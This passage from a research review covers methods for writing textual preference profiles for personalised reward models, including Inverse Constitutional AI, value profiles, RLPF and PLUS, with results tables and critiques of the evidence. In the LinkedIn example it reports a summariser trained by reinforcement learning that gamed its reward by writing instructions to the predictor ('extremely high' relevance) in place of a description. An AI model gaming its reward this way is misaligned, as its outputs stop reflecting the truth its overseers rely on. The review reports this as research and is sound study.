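2. An algorithm groups rules with similar wording.
3. The method keeps one random rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers A, B or "not relevant".
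5. The method drops rules that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top n.

A rule that is right on 30 of 100 pairs, wrong on 10 and irrelevant to 60 gets a score of 20. A rule that is right on all eight pairs it applies to falls below the 10% minimum, so the profile can omit strong preferences about rare situations.

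The principles in the finished list have no weights. A language model reads the whole list and chooses a response, so this method scores principles separately only when selecting them for the list. Findeis and colleagues suggest fitting weights as an extension.

They measured how often a language model agreed with the original choices, with and without the list:

| Choices | Without the list | With the list |
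|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| People's choices in AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| The same choices, reversed | 27% | 66% |
| PRISM, group A | 58% | 77% |
| PRISM, group B | 57% | 61% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo made the choices in the first row and GPT-4o made the others. Only the two AlpacaEval rows test the list on pairs that weren't used to write it. The list helped most when the preferences ran against the model's own. On ordinary human choices it made GPT-4o slightly less accurate, probably because a few short rules replaced a more nuanced judgement. When the researchers picked rules at random from the groups instead of testing them, agreement on the reversed choices fell from 66% to 41%.

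The researchers also wrote lists for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Agreement with the users' choices rose from 83% to 93% for one and from 89% to 94% for the other. But these users had made only 12 and 9 choices, so the gains average about one choice and half a choice. The lists were also based on those same choices, so the result is little evidence of how well they would predict new ones.

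### Several lists can fit the same choices

Findeis and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds and often got different lists of rules. For one Chatbot Arena user, a run produced rules about avoiding anachronisms and explaining the word "plagiarism". Another run on the same choices produced rules favouring detailed explanations, clear accounts of wordplay and an accurate history of the Beatles. Someone using these lists to judge responses to a new question would get quite different guidance from each.

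If two principles in a weighted sum receive identical scores on every response in the data, R depends on their weights only through the sum w₁ + w₂. Weights of 2 and 0 therefore fit exactly as well as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The choice among these weights matters once a new response scores well on one principle and badly on the other, or once the user edits one of the weights.

A rule can reproduce someone's choices without being the reason they made them. Several lists of rules for AlpacaEval included some that favoured redundant or verbose responses, which the people choosing probably weren't following consciously. Findeis and colleagues still consider such a rule useful as a warning, because a reward model trained on the data might learn it too.

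A list's effect also depends on which model applies it. One list that GPT-4o wrote for the reversed choices gave 70% agreement when GPT-4o applied it, but only 59% with Claude 3 Opus and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an extension for principles that are too general. A language model receives an inaccurate principle, along with comparisons the principle gets right and comparisons it gets wrong. The model must then add conditions or exceptions that correct the errors while preserving the correct results. The list can then include conditional principles, but each exception adds a risk of fitting chance patterns in a small set of choices.

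### Labelling pairs under one value at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* starts with 66 values drawn from Claude's constitution and looks for preference pairs that illustrate each one. A judge model, Qwen-3.6-27B, is given a prompt, two responses and one value. It answers A or B to indicate which response follows the value better, or NA if the value is irrelevant or neither response clearly follows it more. Without NA, the judge would have to choose a response even when the value had no bearing on the pair.

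The researchers used the probability of each answer and counted a pair as relevant to value V if

|p_V(A) − p_V(B)| ≥ 0.5

A pair with 55% for A, 3% for B and 42% for NA passes, but one with 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for NA fails because the judge is too divided between A and B. Of 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, 275,377 were relevant to at least one value. The researchers then assigned each pair to at most one value and obtained 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. The other 17 values had too few pairs.

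These labels record which response serves a value, regardless of who originally preferred it, so they can't predict a particular user's choices. The researchers used two training methods to study how learning one value affects others. One used these labels, and the other used synthetic conversations that demonstrated each value.

They then tried to predict these changes before training. Similarity between the values' written definitions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods reached 0.45 by comparing the model's internal activity on responses that supported a value with its activity on responses that opposed it. Two principles can therefore look unrelated on the page and still change together in training, so checking a list for overlap by reading it, or by grouping similar wording as Inverse Constitutional AI does, can miss these connections. Gaebler and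 colleagues saw fewer side effects, perhaps because the rest of their reward stayed in place when they changed a weight.

The same internal measure helped predict how firmly a model holds to several values at once. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then added text to its conversations that contradicted those values. Models resisted this text better when their values were more similar by this measure (correlation 0.43). Similarity of wording again had no clear relationship with resistance. A real person's values may be less alike than those in the most coherent sets, so a model trained on them could be easier to sway.

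## Inferring a written profile from a person's ratings

Findeis and colleagues tested each individual user's list of rules only on the choices it was derived from. A stricter test is to write a profile from some of a person's ratings and use it to predict the rest. Sorensen and colleagues did this on six datasets, calling their descriptions "value profiles". Most of the ratings are opinions or judgements of toxicity, and only one dataset has people choosing between chatbot responses, but the method is the same for any question with a fixed set of answers.

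### Writing the profile and testing it

Besides the summariser, the method uses a second language model called the predictor. It reads the profile and a new question and assigns a probability to each possible answer.

Suppose someone taking a UK opinion survey strongly supports banning cars from city centres and thinks high immigration is good for the country. The summariser might list "Compassion and empathy" and "Social justice and equality" based on answers like these. The predictor then estimates from that list what the person thinks of a universal basic income, without seeing the earlier answers. Sorensen and colleagues describe this arrangement as an autoencoder, a system that compresses its input and then tries to recover the necessary information from the compressed version, which here is ordinary text.

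The researchers prompt the summariser to write an exhaustive bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have. The list may be speculative, and the beliefs should be general enough to apply to other situations. The researchers give the summariser a random number of each person's ratings and hold back at least two for the predictor. They trained the predictor on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so every result concerns people whose ratings were not used to train it. They repeated this with five random splits.

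They trained only the predictor, a version of Google's open model Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The summariser stayed frozen, for three reasons. Language models already wrote good profiles from a prompt alone. Leaving the summariser untrained helped to keep its text understandable to people. And a summariser fitted to one dataset might not work on others. (Later methods train the summariser too.)

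Freezing the summariser stops it from developing a private code, such as putting "honesty" first in the profile of everyone who rates harshly. But the predictor can still learn misleading associations, as in the earlier example of a profile that mentions jokes. Sorensen and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that, with the summariser frozen, a profile can help only through what its words mean.

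Preference attribution is also a problem here because the summariser has to infer people's motives from their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that when several explanations fit, the summariser may pick one arbitrarily.

### How much information a profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues call their measure of predictive fidelity, introduced earlier, usable information. It also allows them to compare profiles with other descriptions of a person:

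usable information = loss with no information − loss with the description

The loss is again the negative log probability the predictor assigned to the person's actual answer, averaged over held-out ratings. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each kind of description. The share of information a profile keeps is its usable information divided by that of the raw examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 0.70 with no information, 0.60 with raw examples and 0.63 with a profile. The raw examples reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile provides 70% of the reduction that the raw examples do.

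The measure of usable information depends on the predictor, so a profile in a language that the predictor can't process would score zero. A summary can contain more usable information than its source if it is easier for the predictor to process, whereas in classical information theory a summary can never contain more information than its source.

These are the results with profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest summariser tested. The researchers calculated the last column from unrounded losses.

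| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Loss, no information | Loss, profile | Loss, raw examples | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions (US) | 10,000 | 0.987 | 0.870 | 0.829 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 0.569 | 0.509 | 0.489 | 76% |
| DICES | Toxicity in conversations | 160 | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 0.852 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 94% |
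| Habermas | Survey questions (UK) | 259 | 1.838 | 1.817 | 1.797 | 52% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 0.684 | 0.665 | 0.676 | 220% |

The profiles kept over 70% on each of the four large datasets, which have between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings. The other two have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and their results are much noisier. The 220% for PRISM is a ratio of two small numbers, 0.020 and 0.009, and the uncertainty in each loss is nearly as large. PRISM is the only one of the six datasets with the kind of data reward models learn from, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much of someone's preferences between responses a profile keeps.

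The "raters" in ValuePrism are written values, rights and duties rather than people, and the ratings record how each one bears on an action. The summariser therefore had to recover a short text that already existed, which explains why the share is so high. It also means the inferred profile can be compared with the original text, which isn't possible with people. Usable information was 0.358 when the predictor received the original value and 0.286, or 80% of that, when it received the inferred profile.

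Keeping 70% of the information in someone's ratings also doesn't mean capturing 70% of their preferences. On OpinionQA, the profile lowered the loss by 12% and the raw answers lowered it by 16%. The predictor got 52.0% of answers right with no information about the person, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with up to 32 raw answers. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because people don't always answer consistently, but nobody knows how much.

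The comparison may also favour the profiles. Sorensen and colleagues write that the profiles and the raw examples came from the same ratings, but they also describe a procedure in which the summariser read every rating selected for it, while the predictor saw at most 32, or 16 on DICES. People in DICES gave about 400 ratings each, so the summariser would have read about 200 on average. If so, a profile written from about 200 ratings provided 71% of what 16 raw ratings did. The problem is much smaller for hate speech and ValuePrism, where the average rater has fewer than 50 ratings in total.

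Raw ratings are still a good option when only accuracy matters. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that predicts individual raters' judgements without writing profiles. The system uses a language model first trained on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary between people or by chance. The prompt then includes a person's own ratings, on average 16 to 35 depending on the dataset, which take up about 2,500 to 2,700 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that this system achieved the best results to date at modelling individual judgements. Summarising ratings in a profile loses some accuracy, but a reader can check a page of bullet points more easily than 35 ratings.

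### Demographic facts

Demographic facts usually add little by the same measure. On hate speech, 18 facts about each rater yielded 0.003 of usable information, compared with 0.060 for a profile. On DICES, five facts yielded 0.002, compared with 0.074 for a profile.

OpinionQA was the exception. Its 11 facts yielded 0.128 of usable information, slightly more than the profile's 0.117, and political ideology alone yielded 0.091. This makes sense because the survey asks about politics, so knowing that people call themselves conservative helps predict their answers. Combining the facts and the profile raised usable information to 0.158, as much as 32 raw answers provided.

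### When the summariser is too weak

The choice of summariser made a large difference. The researchers also had two smaller models write the profiles, with these results for the share of information kept:

| Summariser | OpinionQA | Hatespeech-Kumar | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 18% | −14% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76% | 33% | −36% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

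A negative share means that the predictor did worse with the profile than without it. A predictor can in principle learn to ignore useless text, but this one trained on only about 80 profiles, from half of the 160 raters in DICES. It may have picked up chance associations that didn't hold for new people.

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that larger summarisers write better profiles. Their results support this overall, but the larger Gemma did worse than the smaller one on DICES and slightly better than Gemini on OpinionQA. They used only Gemma and Gemini models, and current models are much stronger, so the exact figures are dated. It is still worth testing whether a fluent profile makes predictions worse, because a reader can't tell from the text.

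*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) contains a profile that is easy to read but describes the task rather than the person. The researchers had a small Llama model describe individual annotators, including one who judged whether pairs of questions were paraphrases. The model wrote that this annotator tends to give high scores to paraphrases and lower scores to other pairs, which is true of anyone who does the task properly. It also interpreted the low scores as a sign of "a lack of understanding".

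### Sorting people by written profiles

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort people into groups. Each group shares one written profile, which avoids the privacy problems of inferring one for every individual. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Take 100 profiles at random. The predictor estimates the answer to every question under each one.
2. For every person and every profile, add up the losses on that person's ratings.
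3. Choose a small set of profiles, such as two or eight, that gives the lowest total loss when each person is matched with the best one in the set.
4. Assign each new person to the profile in the set that best predicts the ratings they have already given.

Sorensen gives an example of the second step. A person has answered yes to two questions and no to a third. Under one profile, the predictor gave these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The loss for matching this person with the profile is

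−log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 1.67

If a second profile gives a loss of 3.04 for the same answers, the person belongs with the first.

There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles out of 100, so instead of trying them all, the algorithm starts with some set of eight, replaces one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the total loss most, and stops when no replacement helps. Most of the computing time goes into the first step. People don't need to have rated the same items, because the predictor can apply any profile to any item. Methods that group people by comparing their ratings directly usually need them to have rated many of the same items.

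On DICES, two groups kept 60% of the usable information in the raw examples, and eight kept 93%. On OpinionQA, Sorensen and colleagues write that two groups kept 51%, although their detailed results give a figure of 56%, and eight kept 77%. Two groups can therefore account for much of the variation that ratings reveal in these datasets. The two OpinionQA groups split largely into liberals and conservatives, even though the algorithm had no demographic data. In DICES, age, gender, race, country and education were spread almost evenly across the groups.

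The groups also predicted ratings better than demographic categories did. Two profiles beat grouping by country on DICES, and four profiles beat grouping by political ideology on OpinionQA and by the importance of religion on hate speech.

Surprisingly, eight shared profiles did better than a separate profile for each person, by 93% to 71% on DICES and 77% to 74% on OpinionQA. One likely reason is that the algorithm selects a profile by how well it predicts, whereas the summariser writes one without feedback on how well it predicts. The best available profile for a person may therefore be one that the summariser wrote about someone else.

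The results were worse on the other two large datasets. Two groups kept nothing on hate speech or ValuePrism, and eight kept 46% and 23%, respectively. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether the algorithm missed the right groups or people's reasons there vary too much to fit a few types. The second explanation seems likely for ValuePrism, which has thousands of different values. On PRISM, the predictor did no better with eight groups than with no information, although the profiles divide chatbot users in a way that sounds sensible, between people who appreciate simplicity and people who appreciate nuanced and comprehensive answers.

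The wording of the group profiles is also less tidy than one would expect from the numbers. The two DICES profiles differ mainly in sensitivity. One begins with a high tolerance for offensive language and the other with a strong reaction to overt negativity. But both include the statement that the rater puts intent before impact, which doesn't help tell the groups apart. Other entries, such as "Possible political bias" and "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", are criticisms of the rater that few people would use to describe their own values.

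*Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a different measure of how well groups explain disagreement, the proportion by which disagreement about an item falls once its labels are divided by inferred value. A score of 1 means that everyone within a group agrees, and 0 means that the division doesn't help. Groups drawn from Schwartz's theory scored close to 1 on the parts of ValuePrism about duties and rights, but those labels came from written duties and rights to begin with, which makes the result less impressive. The score can also rise simply because the groups are small, since a group with only one label contains no disagreement. Testing on held-out ratings, as Sorensen and colleagues did, guards against this.

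### Do the predictions follow the words?

To test faithfulness, Sorensen and colleagues ran the predictor on each item with 100 different profiles and picked the two that produced the most different predictions. They then showed a judge the item, the two profiles and the two sets of predicted probabilities, and asked which profile went with which set. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

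One item is whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The prediction is 92% "moral" for a profile that expresses a strong belief in individual liberty, and 94% "immoral" for one that puts the collective good above individual needs. Most readers would correctly guess which prediction belongs to which profile.

The judge was correct for 96.3% of items on hate speech, 95.5% on DICES, 94.8% on OpinionQA, 91.7% on ValuePrism, 89.8% on Habermas and 80.0% on PRISM. This is good evidence that large differences in wording shift the predictions in a sensible direction.

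But the judge was Gemini, and a Gemini model had also written the profiles, so the two may share associations that a human reader wouldn't have. The test was also easy, because the judge saw only the pair with the largest difference in predictions out of the 4,950 pairs that one hundred profiles form. Two profiles that differ in a single phrase, as they would after a user's edit, might be much harder to match. Even on the easiest pairs, the judge was wrong one time in five on PRISM, the dataset closest to a reward model's task. Matching also checks only whether the direction of a change makes sense and doesn't test whether its size does, so the results are little evidence of controllability.

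In one evaluation in *Descriptive History Representations* (2025), human raters took the judge's place, reading a user's profile and predicting which of two unseen items the user preferred. This tests whether a profile is informative to people, which the test with Gemini can't establish. In a separate test on film ratings, a medium length of about 256 tokens often gave the best recommendations, so longer profiles aren't always better.

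*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also uses a language model as judge, but takes its profiles from people's answers to a survey of Schwartz's values, which removes the guesswork about motives. The judge rates how well the values expressed in a response match those the profile ranks highest. The researchers chose not to ask users whether a response reflected their values, because other qualities of the response could influence the answer. This gives a cleaner measure of whether the response fits the profile, but doesn't measure whether the person would like it. The judge's task is also hard, because even trained annotators agree only moderately about which values a text expresses.

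### Calibration and simulated disagreement

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the person should choose about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance. Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained predictors were well calibrated. Calibration matters for profiles because two people with the same values can still answer differently, and a calibrated predictor's probabilities reflect that.

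Training on the dataset was important for this. Without that training, the chat version of Gemma 2 usually picked the right answer more often than the base version, but the base version usually had lower loss because its probabilities were more realistic.

However, good calibration doesn't show that a profile is accurate. The predictors that used other descriptions of a person were similarly well calibrated. The shared model in the cats and dogs example, which predicts 50% for everyone, is also well calibrated.

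With a calibrated predictor and a stock of profiles, one can simulate a panel of raters and estimate how much they would disagree about a new item. If the predictor gives "toxic" a 90% chance under one profile and 10% under another, the chance that the two raters agree is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If both profiles lead to a 90% probability of the same answer, the chance of agreement is 0.82. Sorensen and colleagues averaged these chances over 100 profiles per item and compared them with how often real raters agreed. The correlation was positive on all three datasets they could use and statistically significant on two, hate speech and ValuePrism. But R², the share of the variation in real agreement that the simulation explains, was below 0.2.

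Some of the shortfall comes from the real ratings, because each item had only about five raters. With five people answering yes or no, the share of pairs that agree can only be 100%, 60% or 40%, so even a perfect simulation would not match it closely. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated panel to find contested items would miss many of them.

One can also try to predict disagreement from the item alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that such work is still relatively scarce, and models the whole spread of ratings from features of the text. This approach needs no profiles, but it can't identify who will disagree. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) use profiles to simulate whole populations. They turn survey answers about core cultural values into written personas, sample personas from the population they want to represent,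 and combine a language model's answers across them. They chose values over demographic or personality traits because those traits are only indirect evidence of what shapes people's answers.

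## Training the summariser and the reward model together

Sorensen and colleagues kept their summariser frozen, so it did not learn from the accuracy of the predictions made from its profiles. Other researchers train the summariser to write more profiles like those that lead to correct predictions.

### Rewarding a summary for a correct prediction

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from prediction feedback", applied this idea to people's ratings of films, books and places. The summariser, a small Gemini model, reads 50 of a person's ratings and writes a summary. A larger, frozen Gemini model reads only the summary and picks the person's next item from four options. The summary earns a reward of 1 if the pick is correct and 0 if it isn't. The researchers offered options because the larger model could rarely guess an exact title, and a summariser that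 almost always gets 0 has little to learn from. They also rewarded short summaries and penalised the summariser for drifting from how it behaved before training.

On the task used in training, the predictor did 13.4% better with the trained summaries than with untrained ones, and 12.4% better than with the full list of ratings, which was almost four times as long. Wu and colleagues also trained a summariser to get high marks from a language model that graded coherence, accuracy and coverage. RLPF's summaries beat these by 22%, so a summary can get high marks and still leave out information that is needed for prediction.

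The trained summaries also did better than untrained ones on 16 of 19 other combinations of task and dataset. Training on books raised the accuracy of predicting people's next CD from 40% to 57%. But training on films made it slightly harder to guess a person's age.

A summariser can also learn to exploit the predictor. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that LinkedIn uses to summarise what jobs its members want. A larger model reads the summary and predicts whether the member will apply for a given job. The researchers tried one reward for correct predictions and another that grew with the predictor's confidence in the correct answer. Under the second reward, one summary stated that the member's relevance score for certain jobs was "extremely high", which is more an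 instruction to the predictor than a description of the member. The summaries also kept growing until the researchers penalised any text over 150 tokens. With such limits, the method worked well enough for LinkedIn to adopt it, and job applications rose by 1.2% in a two-week trial.

### One loss for two models

RLPF needs a predictor that can already use a summary. A small reward model can't do this without training, so Nam and colleagues train the summariser and the reward model together, in a method they call PLUS ("Preference Learning Using Summarization").

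Each training example contains a few of a user's past choices, c, and a new pair in which the user preferred A to B. The summariser reads c and writes a profile, z, without seeing the new pair. The reward model then scores A and B with z in its input. Both models try to minimise the same loss:

L(φ, θ) = −average of log σ(r_φ(A | z) − r_φ(B | z)), where z is drawn from π_θ(z | c)

φ and θ are the weights of the reward model and the summariser, respectively, and π_θ(z | c) is the probability that the summariser writes z after reading c. The loss is the usual one for a profile-conditioned reward model, except that training can also change the profile.

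The reward model can learn from this loss in the ordinary way, because a small change in φ produces a small change in the scores. The summariser can't, because its output is a string of words. A small change in θ doesn't turn "cats" into something slightly closer to "dogs". It only changes how likely the summariser is to write each word. Reinforcement learning works with these probabilities. It treats

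R = log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

as the reward for the whole summary and uses the identity

∇_θ E[R] = E[R · ∇_θ log π_θ(z | c)]

The summariser writes summaries, the reward model's predictions show how useful each one was, and the update makes the more useful ones more likely. The highest possible reward is 0, and a summary that leaves the reward model at 50% gets a reward of −0.69.

The reward arrives only after the last word of the summary, which makes it hard to tell which words helped. PLUS therefore uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds a network, the critic, to estimate the final reward at each word. Words that lead to a higher reward than the critic estimated become more likely. PPO also limits how much one update can change a word's probability.

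Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of examples, usually 256.
2. The summariser writes a profile from each user's past choices.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each new pair, which gives R.
4. PPO updates the summariser while the reward model stays fixed.
5. The reward model trains on the same profiles while the summariser stays fixed.

In the main experiments, the summariser has three billion parameters and the reward model only half a billion. On most tasks, the summariser is given two to four past choices and must write a profile of under 50 words.

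### One update in numbers

Suppose a user likes cats. In the new pair, A is about cats and B is about dogs. The summariser writes two possible profiles, and the reward model gives these (invented) results:

| Profile | r(A given z) − r(B given z) | Probability of A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likes short, factual answers" | 0.1 | 52% | −0.64 |
| "Likes cats, not dogs" | 1.5 | 82% | −0.20 |

The average reward is −0.42. The second profile's reward is 0.22 above it and the first's is 0.22 below, so the update makes the second profile's words more likely and the first's less likely. PLUS compares each reward with the critic's estimate instead of this average. If the summariser had a 20% chance of writing "cats" at some point, PPO's limit removes any benefit from raising that chance beyond 24% in this update.

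Next, the reward model trains on the profiles. The batch also includes dog lovers, some of whom have the same vague profile as the cat lovers. They make the opposite choices, so the score difference under that profile shrinks from 0.1 to 0. Only cat lovers have the specific profile, so its difference grows, say to 2. The rewards are now −0.69 for the vague profile and −0.13 for the specific one. The specific profile's advantage has increased from 0.44 to 0.57, which pushes the summariser harder towards specific profiles in the next round.

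### Cats, dogs and new animals

The real summaries changed in much the same way. Nam and colleagues used a version of the Pets dataset in which half the simulated users prefer cats and half prefer dogs. Before training, one summary described a user as preferring "short, factual information" and rejecting detailed anecdotes. Another mentioned affectionate and playful qualities, which could fit either animal. After training, a summary described a user as "interested in information about cat behavior and properties", and not in dogs.

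This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers took the untrained examples from cases where the prediction was wrong. Such cases were rare, since a reward model that read untrained summaries was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for PLUS. User vectors and raw examples both reached 100%.

The methods differed more when the researchers tested them on users who preferred rabbits or birds, after training only on cats and dogs:

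| Information about the user | Accuracy on new animals |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 49.5% |
| User vector | 44.8% |
| Raw examples | 72.5% |
| Untrained summary | 85.8% |
| PLUS summary | 93.7% |

A reward model that has learned to match "cat" in a profile with "cat" in a response can do the same with "rabbit". A user vector gives it no words to match. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from putting the preference in words. It is less certain that training the summariser helped, because the margin of error is about 10 points for both kinds of summary. The test also changed only the animals, so every user still had a favourite animal and the summariser still had to name it.

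### Results on UltraFeedback

Poddar and colleagues' UltraFeedback-P is a harder test because its conversations cover many topics. A language model had rated the responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A simulated user prefers the response with the higher rating on whatever that user values. In the P2 version, each user values either helpfulness or honesty. In P4, according to Nam and colleagues, users value different subsets of the four attributes. *CoPL* (2025) explains that both versions leave out pairs on which all the users agree.

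These are the results with the smallest reward model, averaged over three runs:

| Information about the user | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| User vector | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw examples | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Untrained summary | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% |

For the last row, the researchers told the reward model in plain words what the user valued. On P2, PLUS matched that row's accuracy within the margin of error. A P2 profile has to convey only whether the user values helpfulness or honesty, and the trained summaries evidently did so. The accuracy is still only 69% because the reward model also has to work out which response has the higher rating, which is hard even for a single type of user. When Poddar and colleagues trained a standard model only on users who valued honesty, it reached 77%.

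On P4, PLUS scored about halfway between the standard model and the one given the true preferences. P4 has more possible users to tell apart, and a handful of choices may fit several of them. A reward model six times as large scored 62.5%, so size was not the problem.

Raw examples contain everything the summariser reads, yet they did little better than no information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on users' past choices, which reversed the correct prediction for a new pair. Small reward models that read raw examples changed their answer only 14% of the time. The models used the text of the examples but mostly missed which response the user had preferred, which a good summary states outright.

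PLUS also worked when the summariser saw only the responses a user had chosen, without the rejected ones, with an accuracy of 68.3% on P2 and 62.5% on P4. Nam and colleagues regard this as closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people see one response at a time. But users in their data had chosen each of these responses over another, so the responses reveal more about the user than those in an ordinary chat.

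### Why both models have to learn

To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers froze one model at a time. All the reward models in this comparison have three billion parameters:

| Summariser | Reward model | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 3 billion parameters | Trained | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | Trained | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Trained, 3 billion parameters | Static | 42.2% | 53.5% |
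| Trained, 3 billion parameters | Trained | 69.9% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o was a far stronger model than the small summariser, but its profiles were of little use on P2. A profile can describe someone well and still omit what distinguishes the users in a dataset. GPT-4o had no information showing that these users differed only in whether they valued helpfulness or honesty, whereas joint training rewarded the small summariser for identifying that difference. On P4, the small summariser beat GPT-4o by less than two points.

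Giving PLUS the four attributes users typically care about raised its accuracy by only about one point, presumably because PLUS had already learned them from the rewards. The same hint might have helped GPT-4o much more, but the researchers tested it only with PLUS and raw examples.

Training the summariser against a frozen reward model worked worst, with results around 50%. RLPF also used a frozen predictor, but it succeeded because that predictor, a large Gemini model, could already answer questions from a summary. The small reward models had not learned how a profile should affect their scores, so their feedback was almost useless.

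### Unstable training and a failed rerun

Joint training can also stall. If the reward model's scores don't depend on the profile, every profile earns the same reward and the summariser gets no training signal. If the profiles are all vague, the reward model can't improve by using them. Once both models start to improve, a profile that earned a high reward in one round may earn a low one in the next, because the reward model has changed.

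Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because it copes fairly well with shifting rewards, but they warn that the results may depend on settings such as the learning rates. For Pets and PRISM, they got better results by greatly reducing the penalty for drifting from the original summariser. They suggest training the reward model first on summaries from the untrained summariser, so that its early feedback is more useful. They also suggest freezing the summariser after one pass through the data and continuing to train only the reward model. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) instead describes training the summariser on examples before reinforcement learning begins.

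When Wang and colleagues ran PLUS themselves, most of its advantage disappeared. With a reward model of the same size, they got these results:

| Method | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 49.9% | 58.4% |
| Raw examples | 53.3% | 60.5% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 75.4% | 64.0% |

They used the original code and tuned the settings as its developers recommended. However, their versions of the datasets differed in having fewer training examples and P4 users who each valued a single attribute. The standard model's score on P2 also fell from 58% to 50%, as one would expect if two equally common types of user disagree on every pair.

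Still, the data can't have been too poor to learn from. The researchers' own method, which adjusts some of the reward model's weights for each user, reached 75.4% on P2 with only four past choices. PLUS gained less than two points from the same choices. The researchers may have put less effort into tuning PLUS than their own method, but the drop from an 11-point gain to less than two is a reason to doubt that PLUS works reliably outside its original set-up.

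### From two attributes to real people

Even if the original P2 result holds up, it is limited evidence about people. The simulated users follow one rule without exception, and the same two types appear in training and testing. The result shows that joint training can discover a hidden difference between two types of user and put it into words, but not how many such differences exist among real people or whether a few choices are enough to reveal them. The larger gap on P4 suggests that the task quickly gets harder as the number of types grows.

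PRISM provides a test with real users. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 participants and tested the models on other conversations by the same people. They also tested them on 308 people who weren't in the training data:

| Information about the user | Known users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| User vector | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Raw examples | 60.1% | 60.6% |
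| Untrained summary | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS summary | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 62.6% | 62.3% |

For known users, PLUS was three points better than the standard model. The test set had only about 1,000 pairs, so chance could move each figure by about three points in either direction. For unseen users, PLUS was three points worse than the standard model, and training made the summariser's profiles less useful. The result for unseen users is more important because a system for the public has to work for people who weren't in its training data.

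Nam and colleagues attribute it to the small size of the dataset relative to the variety of people in it. The standard model does well by predicting what most people prefer. A personalised model has to improve on that, and it can easily do worse if it learns chance associations between profiles and choices. (Whether trained summaries keep their ordinary meaning is a separate question.)

Some of the PRISM profiles also contain very little information. One begins, "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity." Almost anyone could agree with this, and it doesn't help the reward model choose between a long response and a short one.

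On this dataset, using a larger standard model helps about as much as PLUS did for known users. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% accuracy on unseen PRISM users for a standard model with seven billion parameters, about three points more than for one with half a billion. Increasing the size further helps little, since *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% for an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion.

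People's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to try four chatbots, and asked them to rank the chatbots and rate each one from 0 to 100. The chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

### The 72% win rate

In the best-known result for PLUS, GPT-4o's responses with a PLUS summary of the user won 72% of comparisons with its default responses, and GPT-4.1's won 69% against its own. The summaries described unseen PRISM users, for whom the PLUS reward model had done poorly.

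A reward model, rather than users, judged these comparisons. The researchers had trained it on PRISM participants' choices and their survey ratings of how much they cared about eight attributes, such as creativity, factuality and safety. This model, shown in the last row of the table above, predicted unseen users' real choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than the standard model.

A response could also win for reasons unrelated to the individual user. Several of the published summaries describe a preference for detailed and balanced answers. If the judge rates such answers higher for every user, any of these summaries would raise the win rate. One could test this by giving GPT-4o a different user's summary and measuring how far the win rate falls.

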